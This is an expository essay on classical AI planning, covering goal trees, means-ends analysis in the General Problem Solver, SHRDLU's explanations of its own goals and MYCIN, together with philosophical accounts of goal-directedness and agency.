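# Classical planning algorithms, goal-directed behaviour and agency

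## What a planning problem is and what is in dispute about agency

Automated planning is the part of artificial intelligence concerned with programs that work out a course of action in advance. Such a program takes a description of the present situation, a goal, and a description of what each available action does. It returns a sequence of actions that should lead from the situation to the goal. Researchers have written planning programs since the late 1950s, first for puzzles and toy blocks and later for robots.

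A planning program works by mechanical steps, such as comparing two lists, crossing off an item and trying the next one. Yet people who watch a robot carry out the resulting plan tend to describe it in terms of purpose, saying that the robot went to the office to get the key. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree over whether that description is literally true, merely useful, or mistaken. Their disagreement is about agency, which is a system's capacity to act, as opposed to merely having events occur within it.

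### A parcel in a locked room

A simple errand can introduce the vocabulary of planning. A robot is in a hall, and a parcel is in a locked storeroom off the hall. The key is in an office on the other side of the hall. The robot's goal is to be back in the hall with the parcel.

A *state* is a complete description of the situation at one moment, as the planner represents it. Here a state consists of four facts: where the robot is (hall, office or storeroom), whether it has the key, whether the door is open, and whether it has the parcel. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 states, and the planner represents nothing else about the building. An *action model* specifies when the robot can take an action (the precondition) and what the action changes (the effect).

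| Action | Precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Go between hall and office | Robot is in one of them | Robot is in the other |
| Take the key | Robot is in the office | Robot has the key |
| Unlock the door | Robot is in the hall with the key | Door is unlocked |
| Go between hall and storeroom | Robot is in one of them, door is unlocked | Robot is in the other |
| Pick up the parcel | Robot is in the storeroom | Robot has the parcel |

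The *goal* is a partial description of a state. For example, it may require that the robot is in the hall and has the parcel, and leave everything else open. *Representing States, Actions, and Goals*, part of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, also lists goals that require a condition to hold throughout, goals that require a condition to hold at some point along the way, and goals of using as little as possible of some resource, such as fuel. A *plan* is a sequence of actions that, according to the action models, leads from the initial state to the goal. It is still a plan if it fails in practice because, say, somebody has taken the key home.

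*Backward chaining* starts from the goal and looks for an action that could come last. Walking out of the storeroom with the parcel could come last, but picking up the parcel could not, because that happens in the storeroom and the goal requires the robot to be in the hall. To walk out with the parcel, the robot must already be in the storeroom with it, so this becomes a subgoal. Picking up the parcel achieves the subgoal if the robot is in the storeroom. Getting in requires an unlocked door, unlocking it requires the key, and getting the key requires a trip to the office, which the robot can make now. Read in reverse, the chain is a plan of seven actions. (The robot could also enter the hall from the office with the parcel, but it would first have had to carry the parcel out of the hall. To do that it would already need to be in the hall with the parcel, which is the original goal, so the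 planner drops the branch.) A *goal tree* records a goal with its subgoals beneath it, down to single actions. The philosopher John Pollock, in *Goal Regression*, holds that people generally construct plans this way too, and traces the idea back at least to Aristotle.

*Forward search* starts from the hall and tries every action the robot can take. At first the robot can only go to the office. From there it can take the key or go back, which repeats an earlier state. The search continues this way, discarding repeats, and the ninth state on its list, counting the initial state, satisfies the goal. The plan is the same seven actions. In a bigger building the list would become unmanageably long, so forward planners usually rely on a *heuristic*, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. For instance, if the robot is outside the storeroom without the parcel, it needs at least three more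 actions, because it must enter, pick up the parcel and leave.

The two methods use the goal differently. Backward chaining generates the whole search from the goal, and *Regression Planning*, from the same textbook, points out that the space of subgoals is the same wherever the robot starts. In forward search, according to *Forward Planning*, the space of states is the same whatever the goal. The goal affects only the stopping test and the heuristic, if there is one.

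A *world model* is whatever inside a system lets it predict what its actions would lead to. In the errand example, the action models serve as the world model. In *Math for AI Safety*, the mathematician Levine (2026) builds a more general version from two rules, one for what the system will observe in each state of the world and one for how its actions change that state. Either rule can be wrong about the world. In his example, a pizza drone's map labels a highway as the delivery address, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic.

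A *utility* is a number that measures how good an outcome is by the system's own standard of choice. A goal only divides outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable, whereas a utility allows trade-offs. Suppose the parcel adds 10 and each action subtracts 1, so the seven-action plan has a utility of 3. A porter always has a spare key, but fetching it makes the plan nine actions long, which lowers the utility to 1. Suppose also that the office key is missing with probability *p*, and that the robot gives up if it finds an empty hook after its first action, for a utility of −1. The office plan then has an expected utility of 3(1 − *p*) − *p*, or 3 − 4*p*, which is higher than the porter plan's utility when *p* is below one half.

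A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation, however the rule was produced. For the errand, it could be a table: in the hall without the key, go to the office; in the office without the key, take it; and so on. A planner could fill in the table by solving the errand from every state, or a programmer could quickly write it by hand.

### Two senses of "goal-directed"

If one robot runs the hand-written table and another runs a planner, and both start in the hall, they will perform the same seven actions.

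In the *behavioural* sense, a system is goal-directed if assuming that it pursues a goal predicts its behaviour well. Both robots are goal-directed in this sense. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) contrasts this behavioural approach with a mechanistic one, which looks for goals in a system's internal states. The *structural* sense also concerns what is inside the system. In this sense, a system is goal-directed if it contains a representation of a goal that, together with a world model, causes its choice of actions. Only the planner meets this definition, because the other robot's table lists what to do in each place but has no entry that represents a goal for the parcel.

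The difference shows if somebody moves the key to a hook in the storeman's kitchen. Once the kitchen and the key's new position are added to the planner's description of the building, the planner produces a new plan for the same goal. The table has nowhere to record the change, so its robot keeps visiting the office until somebody rewrites the lines. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) treats the way goals readily combine with new knowledge about the world as perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. Animal behaviour can also lack this flexibility. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, describe the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and then pulls the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp goes back to the dragging step,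 and it will do this dozens of times without changing its routine.

The senses can also diverge in the opposite direction. If the planner's map mislabels the boiler room as the storeroom, the planner still contains the goal, and the goal still causes its choices. But an observer who sees the robot rattling the boiler-room door would be unlikely to guess that its behaviour has anything to do with a parcel.

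A big enough table, with lines for every place the key could be, would remove the difference in behaviour but not the difference in how the behaviour is produced. Russell and Norvig accordingly distinguish the table of a system's responses to everything it might perceive, which describes the system from outside, from the program that produces them. Levine notes that the same behaviour fits many pairings of a goal with a world model (a robot on its way to the office may be after the key, or may have been told to wait there). Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, only a sign of how well some formal model fits the system. This is a serious worry for animals and trained neural networks, but less so for a planner whose programmer wrote the goal into the code, where anyone can read it.

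### Four accounts of agency

Whether either kind of goal-directedness is enough for agency depends on what an agent is, and accounts of agency differ greatly in how much they require.

AI textbooks set the weakest conditions for agency. Russell and Norvig define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. Both errand robots meet this definition, and so does a thermostat, as Russell and Norvig accept. They offer the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems" and remark that one could treat even a pocket calculator as an agent, though one would learn little from doing so. Poole and Mackworth, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, reserve the word "purposive" for agents that have preferences or goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) observes that the conditions AI researchers discuss are generally much looser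 than those for human agency, which explains why people in this debate sometimes talk past one another.

The standard account in philosophy, which goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, requires an agent to have beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry defines agency as the capacity for intentional action, and an action as intentional if the agent's mental states both make sense of it and cause it in the right way. "In the right way" excludes cases like Davidson's climber, who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire causes the movement, but the movement is not an intentional action.

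Anscombe and Davidson both took from Aristotle the idea that an action done for a reason fits a practical syllogism, in which one premise gives the goal and the other a way of attaining it. A step of backward chaining has the same structure. Whether it amounts to desire and belief depends on how demanding the definitions of those words are. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), the philosopher List defines a belief as anything that represents how things are, and a desire as anything that represents a state to be brought about or ranks several such states. The planner has both by these definitions, and List quotes the computer scientist Tim Miller as saying that in classical planning, goals stand in for desires and the environment model for beliefs. On Robert Stalnaker's account, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes, to desire something is just to be disposed to act in ways that would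 tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Even the table robot arguably qualifies on this account, and also under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by ascribing beliefs, desires and rationality to it. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) takes a similar view, counting a system as an agent to the extent that it adapts its actions *as if* it had beliefs and goals. Davidson himself would have rejected all of these views, because he thought that such attitudes require language, and so denied them to dogs as well as robots.

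Michael Bratman adds a further demand. He regards intentions as commitments that an agent has settled on and that shape its later reasoning, not merely as combinations of belief and desire. A robot that reopens the choice between office and porter at every step has a goal and a world model, but it has made no such commitment.

The most demanding accounts of agency require the agent's purposes to be its own. Harry Frankfurt held that persons differ from other agents in caring which desires move them. David Velleman argued that because an agent can disown any of the attitudes that cause an action, those attitudes never amount to the agent taking part in it. Alfred Mele replied that someone who acts on a motive they disown does take part, though defectively, and that the standard theory was never meant to explain the finest kinds of human agency. Mele's reply looks right as a defence of the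 theory. But it gives little support for counting the errand robot as an agent, because the robot has no attitude towards its goal, which came from whoever wanted the parcel.

A biological version of the demand does not fit the ascending order. Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credit bacteria with minimal agency because a bacterium keeps itself in existence through its own metabolism, and so has at least one goal of its own, to continue existing. It needs no representation of that goal, and no beliefs or desires. By this measure, no artificial system yet has even minimal agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, attributes part of the difficulty to philosophers' habit of starting from human intentional action, which makes it hard to say anything positive about simpler forms.

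### The argument from mechanism

Many people who deny that planners are agents do not go through these accounts one by one. They rely on a shorter argument:

1. A planner only carries out mechanical steps.
2. Whatever only carries out mechanical steps has no goals and makes no choices.
3. So a planner is no agent.

The conclusion depends on the further assumption that agents must have goals and make choices. The bare textbook definition does not include this assumption, but the more demanding accounts do in some form, so it is fair to grant.

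The main problem with the argument is that "only" is ambiguous. It may mean that each individual step of the planner is mechanical. The opening premise is then plainly true, but the next one needs defending, since a process often has properties that its individual steps lack. Or it may mean that nothing besides the mechanical description is true of the planner, in which case the opening premise assumes the conclusion.

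List defends the first of these points with the example of a computer, which is a physical system in which electricity flows through microchips and also a machine running a word processor. The first description does not make the second false. He also cites Dennett's description of a human being as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism. If a system made of mindless parts cannot have goals, then neither can humans. One can consistently accept that conclusion, but the objection is then no longer specific to planners. Someone who thinks that people have something more, perhaps consciousness or a living body, should object that planners lack it, not that they are mechanisms.

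List's reply removes an obstacle but does not show that any particular planner has goals. He proposes a test for that. If assuming that a system has goals explains it well, this is evidence that it has them, especially if no other explanation works, just as the success of explanations that use gravity is evidence for gravity. The errand planner does only modestly on this test, because it has just 24 states and a patient person could follow every step on paper without mentioning a goal.

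*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) makes a different sceptical argument, that AI systems are not known to have mental states as philosophers have traditionally discussed them, and so appear to lack the basis of genuine agency. Pointing to levels of description does not answer this argument.

### Four questions for any planner

"Has a goal" runs together several things that one can check separately.

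*Does the system contain a representation of a goal?* The errand planner does, in the form of two conditions that anyone can find in its memory, but the table robot does not.

*Does the representation steer behaviour?* A sticker on the robot's casing that reads "fetch the parcel" represents a goal but has no effect on what the robot does. Answering this question for a program requires finding where the code tests the goal and how the program's behaviour depends on the result.

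*Would behaviour change if the goal or the world model changed?* List gives the general form of this check. A state is the difference-making cause of an action if the action would not have happened without it, and would still have happened with it in other, similar circumstances. A system can pass this check for its goal but fail it for a world model. For example, turning a thermostat's dial changes the temperature at which the room settles. But if the thermostat's output is wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater, as Levine suggests, each drop in temperature triggers more cooling, because the thermostat does not track what its output does.

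*Whose goal is it?* Levine describes an "old reflex" of saying that software has no goals and that the goal belongs solely to the human operator. He thinks the reflex is right about calculators and compilers but increasingly unhelpful for AI agents. The errand planner falls between these cases. The parcel errand was somebody else's idea, but nobody told the robot to get the key. The planner's own search produced that subgoal.

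## The General Problem Solver: breaking a goal into subgoals

Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology built the General Problem Solver, or GPS, around the step from a goal to a subgoal. They had a first version in 1957. Their earlier program, the Logic Theorist, proved theorems in symbolic logic with methods that came largely from its designers' introspection and suited only logic. For GPS they wanted methods that people use and that would carry over from one subject to another. So they asked college sophomores to solve logic problems while thinking aloud, and wrote the program to reproduce what the students said and wrote down.

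### Three kinds of goal

GPS can work on a problem once a programmer has described it in terms of objects and operators. An operator turns one object into another. *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1959) gives the example of a saw, which turns logs into boards. In chess the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In logic the objects are formulas and the operators are rules of inference. An object corresponds to a state in the errand, and an operator corresponds to an action, with its input form as the precondition and its output form as the effect.

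The program has three kinds of goal and a method for each:

- *Transform object a into object b.* The program compares the two objects. If it finds no difference, it has achieved the goal. If it finds one, it sets up the goal of reducing that difference, and then the goal of transforming whatever results into *b*.
- *Reduce the difference d between a and b.* The program looks in a table that lists, for each kind of difference, the operators that affect it. It picks one and sets up the goal of applying it to *a*.
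- *Apply operator q to object a.* The program compares *a* with the input form of *q*. If *a* fits, the program produces the new object. If not, it sets up the goal of transforming *a* into something that fits.

Applying an operator can therefore require a transformation, which requires reducing a difference, which requires applying another operator. The three methods call one another repeatedly, and their calls form a goal tree. Newell and colleagues named this procedure means-ends analysis.

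Besides the objects and operators, means-ends analysis needs a ranking of the differences by how hard they are to remove. GPS works on the hard ones first, even if this creates new differences, as long as the new ones are easier. For logic, the programmers supplied both the ranking and the table that links differences to operators. They thought it would not be difficult to have the program work out the table by comparing each operator's input and output forms.

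### The car that will not start

The 1959 paper introduces means-ends analysis with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. What separates the situation he has from the one he wants is distance, and his car changes distance. But the car won't work, because it needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but the shop does not know that he needs one. That is a problem of communication, and a telephone allows communication. The knowledge he draws on would fit into a small table of the kind GPS uses:

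| Difference | Operator that affects it | What the operator needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Drive the car | A car that works |
| Dead battery | Have the repair shop fit a new one | A shop that knows about the problem |
| Shop does not know | Telephone | A telephone within reach |

Sorted into the three kinds of goal, his reasoning gives this tree:

```
Transform: son at home  ->  son at nursery school
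  Reduce: distance
    Apply: drive the car
      Transform: car that won't work  ->  car that works
        Reduce: dead battery
          Apply: have the shop fit a new battery
            Transform: shop unaware  ->  shop aware
              Reduce: lack of communication
                Apply: telephone
```

The telephone call is the only thing on the list that he can do immediately. Once he has made it, he can achieve the goals above it one at a time, from the bottom up. After each success, the program would compare the new object with the wanted one again, since they may still differ. For instance, if father and son drive as far as the nursery's car park, they still have a short distance to go, and driving is no longer the operator for it.

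The subgoals at the bottom of the tree do not resemble the goal at the top. Nothing about a telephone call to a garage suggests taking a child to school, so an observer who saw only the call would have to know the whole tree to explain its purpose.

### A run in symbolic logic

GPS did not solve the nursery-school problem, which was only an illustration. A typical early task was to turn the formula R ∧ (¬P → Q), "R, and if not P then Q", into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, "Q or P, and R". The program found this derivation:

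| Formula | How the program got it |
|---|---|
| R ∧ (¬P → Q) | Given |
| (¬P → Q) ∧ R | Swap the two sides |
| (P ∨ Q) ∧ R | Rewrite "if not P then Q" as "P or Q" |
| (Q ∨ P) ∧ R | Swap P and Q |

GPS went through sixteen goals to make three rule applications. It first compared the two formulas and found a difference in position, because R was on the left in one and on the right in the other. The table listed the swapping rule for that difference, and the formula fitted the rule's input form, so GPS applied it. The next comparison found a difference in connective, an "if" where the goal had an "or". The first rule in the table for this difference works on formulas that already contain an "or", so to use it GPS would have had to turn the "if" into an "or", which was the change the rule was meant to make. GPS rejected that subgoal because its difference was no easier than that of the goal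 above it, and went on to the next rule in the table, which worked.

That test keeps GPS from going in circles, but it also makes the program depend on how the programmer classifies differences. In the parcel errand, the initial state and the goal differ only with respect to the parcel. GPS would therefore begin with "pick up the parcel", the sixth of the seven actions, whereas backward chaining began with the seventh. Picking up the parcel requires a change of position, which requires opening the door, which requires the key, which requires another change of position, the trip to the office. If the table has a single entry for "wrong position", the trip to the office counts as no easier than the change of position it is meant to help with, and GPS fails to solve a solvable problem. It succeeds if the programmer lists "on the wrong side of the locked door" and "in the wrong open room" separately,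 and ranks the door and the key between them.

Newell and colleagues acknowledged another weakness, that means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead. They added a method that solves a simplified problem first. To turn (R → ¬P) ∧ (¬R → Q) into ¬(¬Q ∧ P), the program ignores the connectives, the negations and the order of the letters, which leaves the much easier problem of turning (PR)(QR) into (PQ). It solves that, then tries to apply the same sequence of rules to the full formulas. The first plan it made this way failed on the full formulas, but another worked. Newell and colleagues called this method "planning". Researchers later adopted a broader definition of the word, under which everything GPS does counts as planning.

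### The program beside a student

Newell and Simon's *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961) compares the program's trace on a problem, step by step, with a transcript of a student working on the same problem aloud.

The early part matches well. The student considered a rule that keeps one half of the formula and discards the other, but dropped it because it would lose either the P or the Q. GPS applied the rule, compared the result with the goal, found that Q was missing and abandoned the attempt. Both then aimed to use a rule that combines two halves sharing a letter, and both worked out that each "if" first had to become an "or". The student even talked in terms of differences, remarking that the combining rule would fit except that one R needed a negation sign.

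The student's behaviour also differed from that of GPS. The student changed both halves of the formula at once, whereas GPS changed one and then the other. After running into trouble with the negation sign, the student said it would have been better to change only the left half, and went back to do that. GPS could abandon a goal and try another operator, but it could not review a completed step and judge it a mistake.

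The match between GPS and the transcript is limited evidence. It covers one student and one problem, and Newell and his colleagues had designed GPS to fit such transcripts, so some agreement was to be expected. It does show that a person's spoken reasoning about means and ends can have the same structure as a mechanical procedure, down to the order of the subgoals. This counts against the view that a machine cannot have that structure, but it does not rule out that the student's thinking involved something more, which the transcript leaves out.

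### How general it was

The program was called general because its problem-solving methods were separate from the facts about any particular subject. In the version described in Newell (1963), *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, the core took up 4,700 words of computer memory and made no reference to any subject. The part for logic took another 2,100 words, and a part for the puzzle about missionaries and cannibals crossing a river took 900. Each goal in the tree needed 100 to 150 words, compared with about 30 for a formula, because the program stored each goal's type, its place in the tree and a record of what the program had already tried.

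George Ernst and Newell tested the program's generality properly in *GPS: A Case Study in Generality and Problem Solving* (1969), using eleven kinds of problem. Seven were puzzles: the missionaries and cannibals, the Tower of Hanoi, a father and two sons sharing a small boat, a monkey that needs a box to reach bananas, three coins, water jugs, and the bridges of Königsberg. The other four were integrating mathematical expressions, proving theorems in the predicate calculus (a richer logic than that of the early runs), parsing sentences and continuing a series of letters. This was a wide range for one program, but none of the problems was much bigger than a magazine puzzle, and a person had to choose the objects, operators and differences for each one. Much of the intelligence probably went into that choice, as the example of the two position differences suggests.

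The 1959 paper had already said that the program had too little information about its subjects and would need to learn special methods for each. In proving a trigonometric identity, GPS roughly followed the textbook advice to reduce everything to sines and cosines, but it needed 33 goals to do so and didn't have the advice in any form it could reuse. The National Academy of Sciences memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes the rest of Newell's career as increasingly an effort to overcome such inflexibilities, which led to the Soar system in his last decade.

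### How a future state can explain a present act

The father telephones the garage so that his son will be at nursery school. This seems to explain the call by an event that has not happened yet, and may never happen if the garage is closed. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who called the belief that future events help to bring themselves about "a species of superstition" and said that many scientists reject talk of purposes because they equate it with this belief.

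In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow proposed a way to explain purposeful behaviour without treating the future goal as its cause. Some people regard the paper as the beginning of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. It counts behaviour as purposeful if it is directed at a final condition in which the system has a definite relation to another object, such as hitting it. The paper is mainly interested in behaviour that works by negative feedback, where the system registers how far off target it is and uses the error to correct its movement. One of its examples is a target-seeking torpedo. If the torpedo homes in on engine noise and drifts to the left of the ship, the noise is stronger on its right, and the rudder turns it back. The torpedo is steered by the noise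 it detects at the time, not by the future collision.

The philosopher Richard Taylor replied in 1950 that if ordinary prior causes explain all this, talk of purpose is unnecessary. This is close to the argument from mechanism, and the same answer applies. Purposes that lack a target are harder to explain by feedback. A person can search a coat for keys that are in another coat, and no signal from the keys guides the search. The philosopher Israel Scheffler called this the difficulty of the missing goal-object.

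GPS suggests a different answer. Its goal is a formula stored in memory from the start of the run. A comparison between that formula and another one causes the program to choose the swapping rule, and both formulas exist at the time of the comparison. The desired object does not have to exist outside the memory, or even be possible. The Königsberg bridge problem is to find a walk that crosses each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, and Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century that there is no such walk. A description of the finished walk could still direct GPS's search for it.

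The two answers overlap. A thermostat works by feedback, but the setting on its dial already represents a temperature that the room may never reach. Means-ends analysis resembles feedback, since it measures a difference and acts to reduce it. But GPS does this on descriptions, before anything happens in the world, and it can take up a difference that has no obvious connection with the original one. A device that acted only to shorten the distance between the boy and the school would never telephone a garage, because the call doesn't change that distance. Feedback is enough to steer a torpedo, but the father's call also requires something like the tree of subgoals.

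### The driver who is wrong about the supermarket

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, generalizes the planner's answer with the example of someone driving to the supermarket, where every turn seems to happen for the sake of arriving. According to Yudkowsky, the causes of each turn all come before it: a representation of arriving in the driver's mind, a mental street map, a planning mechanism that searches for a route on that map, and the nerves that carry the decision to the hands. His best evidence is the driver who is mistaken about where the supermarket is. That driver goes to the place marked on the mental map, and someone who knew the map could predict the mistake. If the arrival itself caused the turns, the car would reach the supermarket despite the driver's mistake.

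He calls the belief in a pull from the future one of three fallacies. Another is to expect purposeful behaviour from things that have no planner. A person who thinks water runs downhill in order to reach the bottom may expect it to avoid puddles on the way, but water cannot look ahead, so it gets stuck in them. The third is to treat a purpose as a property of an event itself, when it belongs to an agent who wants the event's consequences.

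One reader objected that the argument only hides its references to the future. Saying that Mary *desires* to be at the supermarket, or that she *predicts* and *plans*, still refers to a future state, and without that state there is no way to tell whether she has succeeded. The reader added that Aristotle, who is usually blamed for the idea, never claimed that future events act on present ones. A shovel, for example, is for digging even if nobody ever digs with it.

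The objection is right about the language but does not restore backward causation. A desire can be about the future without the future causing anything, just as a painting can depict a dragon even though dragons don't exist. But the objection does show that Yudkowsky's explanation relies on mental states that are *about* something, and that he needs to explain how a mechanism can have such states.

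GPS supplies a modest part of an account of how a goal can refer to the future. It stores its starting formula and its goal formula in the same notation, as the same kind of data, and marks neither with a date. One of them counts as the goal because the program tests each new formula against it and stops when the two are identical. If a programmer swapped the starting and goal formulas, GPS would work in the opposite direction. So, at least in this simple case, a formula refers to the future because of the part it plays in the procedure. Success is harder to explain by the procedure alone. If a bug made the program stop at the wrong formula, the procedure would still register a success, and we could call that an error only by appealing to what Newell, Shaw and Simon meant the program to do.

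Another commenter pointed out that nobody could predict the car's path from the driver's mind alone, since a road may be closed and the driver will then go another way. This is consistent with the claim that present causes are enough, because the closed road is also in the present. But it shows that drivers use feedback as well as a map, since they watch where they are going and correct for what they find. The General Problem Solver never had to deal with unexpected changes, because its formulas changed only when it changed them.

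### Calling a data structure a goal

The planner's answer depends on there being a goal in the program, and Drew McDermott, an AI researcher, thought his colleagues were too quick to assume such things. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he complained about "wishful mnemonics", his term for names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL that programmers give to pieces of code. Such names mislead people, first of all the programmer, into thinking that the code does what the word means. He advised calling the main loop of an "understanding" program something like G0034 and seeing whether anyone could still be persuaded that it understood. GPS was one of his examples. He thought its grand name had caused needless excitement, and that "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been more accurate.

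McDermott had a point about the documentation. Newell's guide explains goals as data structures that describe "the situations GPS wishes to obtain", and nothing in it shows that GPS wishes anything. The code, however, nearly passes McDermott's test as it stands. Its programming language allowed only short labels, so the cell that holds the name of the current goal is Y2, the cell for the goal's type is Y3, and the routine that compares two formulas is R20. A reader who had never seen the word "goal" could work out from the code that the program compares one formula after another with a fixed one, picks rules according to the differences, and stops when no differences remain.

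That is the basis of the reply to McDermott's complaint about begging the question. A structure is a goal because of what it does, whatever its label, and one can find out what it does, without begging the question, by changing its contents. Suppose a programmer replaces the target (Q ∨ P) ∧ R with R ∧ (Q ∨ P). GPS no longer detects R as out of place in its first comparison, so it never swaps the two sides, and the derivation takes two rule applications instead of three. If the programmer instead deletes the table entry that connects differences in position with the swapping rule, GPS keeps the same goal but cannot reach it. The stored formula therefore affects what GPS does, in combination with the program's information about what its operators change, as the structural sense of "goal-directed" requires.

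The reply is less successful at explaining what the goal is about. This hardly matters in a logic problem, because the formula in memory is exactly what the program has to produce, but it matters when the goal is to get a boy to nursery school. If someone encoded that problem for GPS and replaced "son" with "parcel" and "nursery school" with "depot" throughout, the program would go through exactly the same steps. The causal role of the stored description makes it a goal and determines how it guides the search, but GPS depends entirely on the people who read its output for the goal to be about a child.

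## SHRDLU: a program that can say why it acted

The General Problem Solver kept a tree of goals, but to find out why it had applied a rule, a person had to read through the printed trace. Around 1970 Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that can answer questions in English about why it acted. It controls a simulated robot called SHRDLU, a name people now use for the whole program. The robot has one hand, which moves blocks and pyramids around on a table with a box on it. The scene exists only as a drawing on a display screen. A person types a sentence, and about ten or fifteen seconds later the program moves something or prints an answer.

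Winograd's main interest was language. He thought a computer could not interpret sentences without knowledge of their subject, so he chose a subject small enough for the program to cover thoroughly. The part of SHRDLU that matters for the question of agency carries out commands and keeps a record of having done so.

### From a request to a plan

The program describes the current state of the scene as a list of facts, such as which block supports which. It stores its knowledge of how to get things done in procedures written in PLANNER, a programming language that Carl Hewitt had designed. In most programming languages, one procedure starts another by name, but a PLANNER procedure can instead state a goal, and the system looks for any procedure whose heading matches that goal. Winograd (1971), in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, gives the example of checking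 whether an object is sturdy. A procedure about support and a procedure about building houses may both need this check, and neither has to specify how to do it. If a programmer adds a new test for sturdiness, both procedures can use it without being changed.

When a procedure sets a goal, the system first checks its list of facts and stops there if the goal is already true. Otherwise it runs a matching procedure, which sets further goals that are handled the same way. This is backward chaining, as in the parcel errand, except that the programmer has written a recipe for each kind of goal. The recipe for grasping an object is to check that the hand can lift it, get rid of anything else in the hand, clear the object's top, move the hand there and take hold. Most of the block-moving recipes also include a recommended procedure for each subgoal, so the system rarely has to search much for a match.

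If a goal fails, PLANNER returns to its most recent choice and tries another option. Winograd illustrates this *backtracking* with a few facts: Turing and Socrates are human, Socrates is Greek, and all humans are fallible. Asked to find a fallible Greek, the system may try Turing first. It establishes that he is fallible but not that he is Greek, so it returns to the point where it chose Turing and takes Socrates instead. SHRDLU plans movements in the same way. During planning, a procedure for moving the hand only adds a movement to a list, and a later failure can erase that movement. The hand on the screen stays still until the list is complete.

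### AND nodes and OR nodes

The goals form a tree in which an *AND node* requires all of its subgoals and an *OR node* requires only one. A solution is a part of the tree that includes the top goal, every subgoal of each AND node it contains, and one subgoal of each OR node it contains. Its branches must end in facts that are already true or in steps the program can carry out directly.

The sample dialogue in Winograd (1973), in *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding*, opens with a request to pick up a big red block, which has a green block on top of it. Slightly simplified, the tree looks like this:

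```
Pick up the red block                           AND
  Grasp the red block                           AND
    Clear its top                               AND
      Get rid of the green block                OR
        Put it on the table                     AND
          Find a free space
          Put it in that space                  AND
            Grasp the green block               AND
              Clear its top                     (already true)
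              Move the hand there, take hold
            Move the hand to the space
            Let go
        Put it on something else                (if the table fails)
    Move the hand to the red block, take hold
  Raise the hand
```

"Clear its top" has one subgoal here, but it would have two if two objects were on the red block. The grasping recipe occurs twice, the second time as an indirect subgoal of the first. If we take the table branch and read the hand's steps from top to bottom, we get the plan: move to the green block, take hold, move to the free space, let go, move to the red block, take hold, raise the hand.

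The program needs backtracking mainly because the subgoals of an AND node can interfere with one another. Suppose it has to clear away three blocks, and there are four places that can each hold one block. Choosing a place for each block separately gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, but only 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of them put no two blocks in the same place. Instead of listing the combinations, the program takes the first option at each choice and reopens a choice only when something fails. For example, a block it planned to put on the table may be in the way of a later step. The program then returns to the goal of getting rid of that block and tries another place.

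### Moving up and down the tree

As it works, the program stores an *event* for each of its larger goals, such as putting one block on another. Each event has a start time, an end time and a reason, which is the nearest stored goal above it in the tree. The program does not store every movement of the hand, but if it put an object somewhere, it can infer that it first picked the object up.

Later in the dialogue, the person asks for a stack of both red blocks and either a green cube or a pyramid, a request that is itself an AND with an OR inside it. To build the stack, the program has to move a green pyramid out of the way. The relevant branch of the tree is:

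```
Request from the user
  Stack up the red cube, a large red block and a large green cube
    Put the red cube on a large green cube
      Clean off the red cube
        Get rid of the green pyramid
          Pick up the green pyramid
```

When the person asks why it picked up the pyramid, the program says it did so to get rid of the pyramid. Asked "why?" again, it answers "to clean off the red cube". Each further "why?" gets an answer one level higher, and the fifth gets "because you asked me to".

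The program answers "How?" by listing the subgoals directly beneath a goal. For the stack, these are putting a large red block on the table, a large green cube on that and the red cube on top, and letting go each time. A goal at the lowest level has no subgoals to list, so the program prints that it can't analyse how.

A good dialogue is weak evidence by itself. ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychiatrist, could ask plausible "why" questions just by rearranging its users' words. Winograd later said he had worked through SHRDLU's dialogue line by line, and that other questions had only some chance of getting an answer. But SHRDLU's reasons come from the goals that produced its movements. If the red cube had been clear from the start, the program would not have had the goal of getting rid of the pyramid, so it could not have given that goal as a reason. When the person asks why it dropped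 a block that it never dropped, it replies that it can't explain a non-existent event.

People are not always so reliable at saying why they acted. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as the reason.

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford in the 1970s, used the same technique in medicine. It worked backwards through several hundred if-then rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics, and asked the doctor for any facts it lacked. The doctor could type WHY instead of answering, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply and what that rule would help to establish. Typing WHY again showed the next higher goal, and typing HOW showed the rules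 behind a conclusion.

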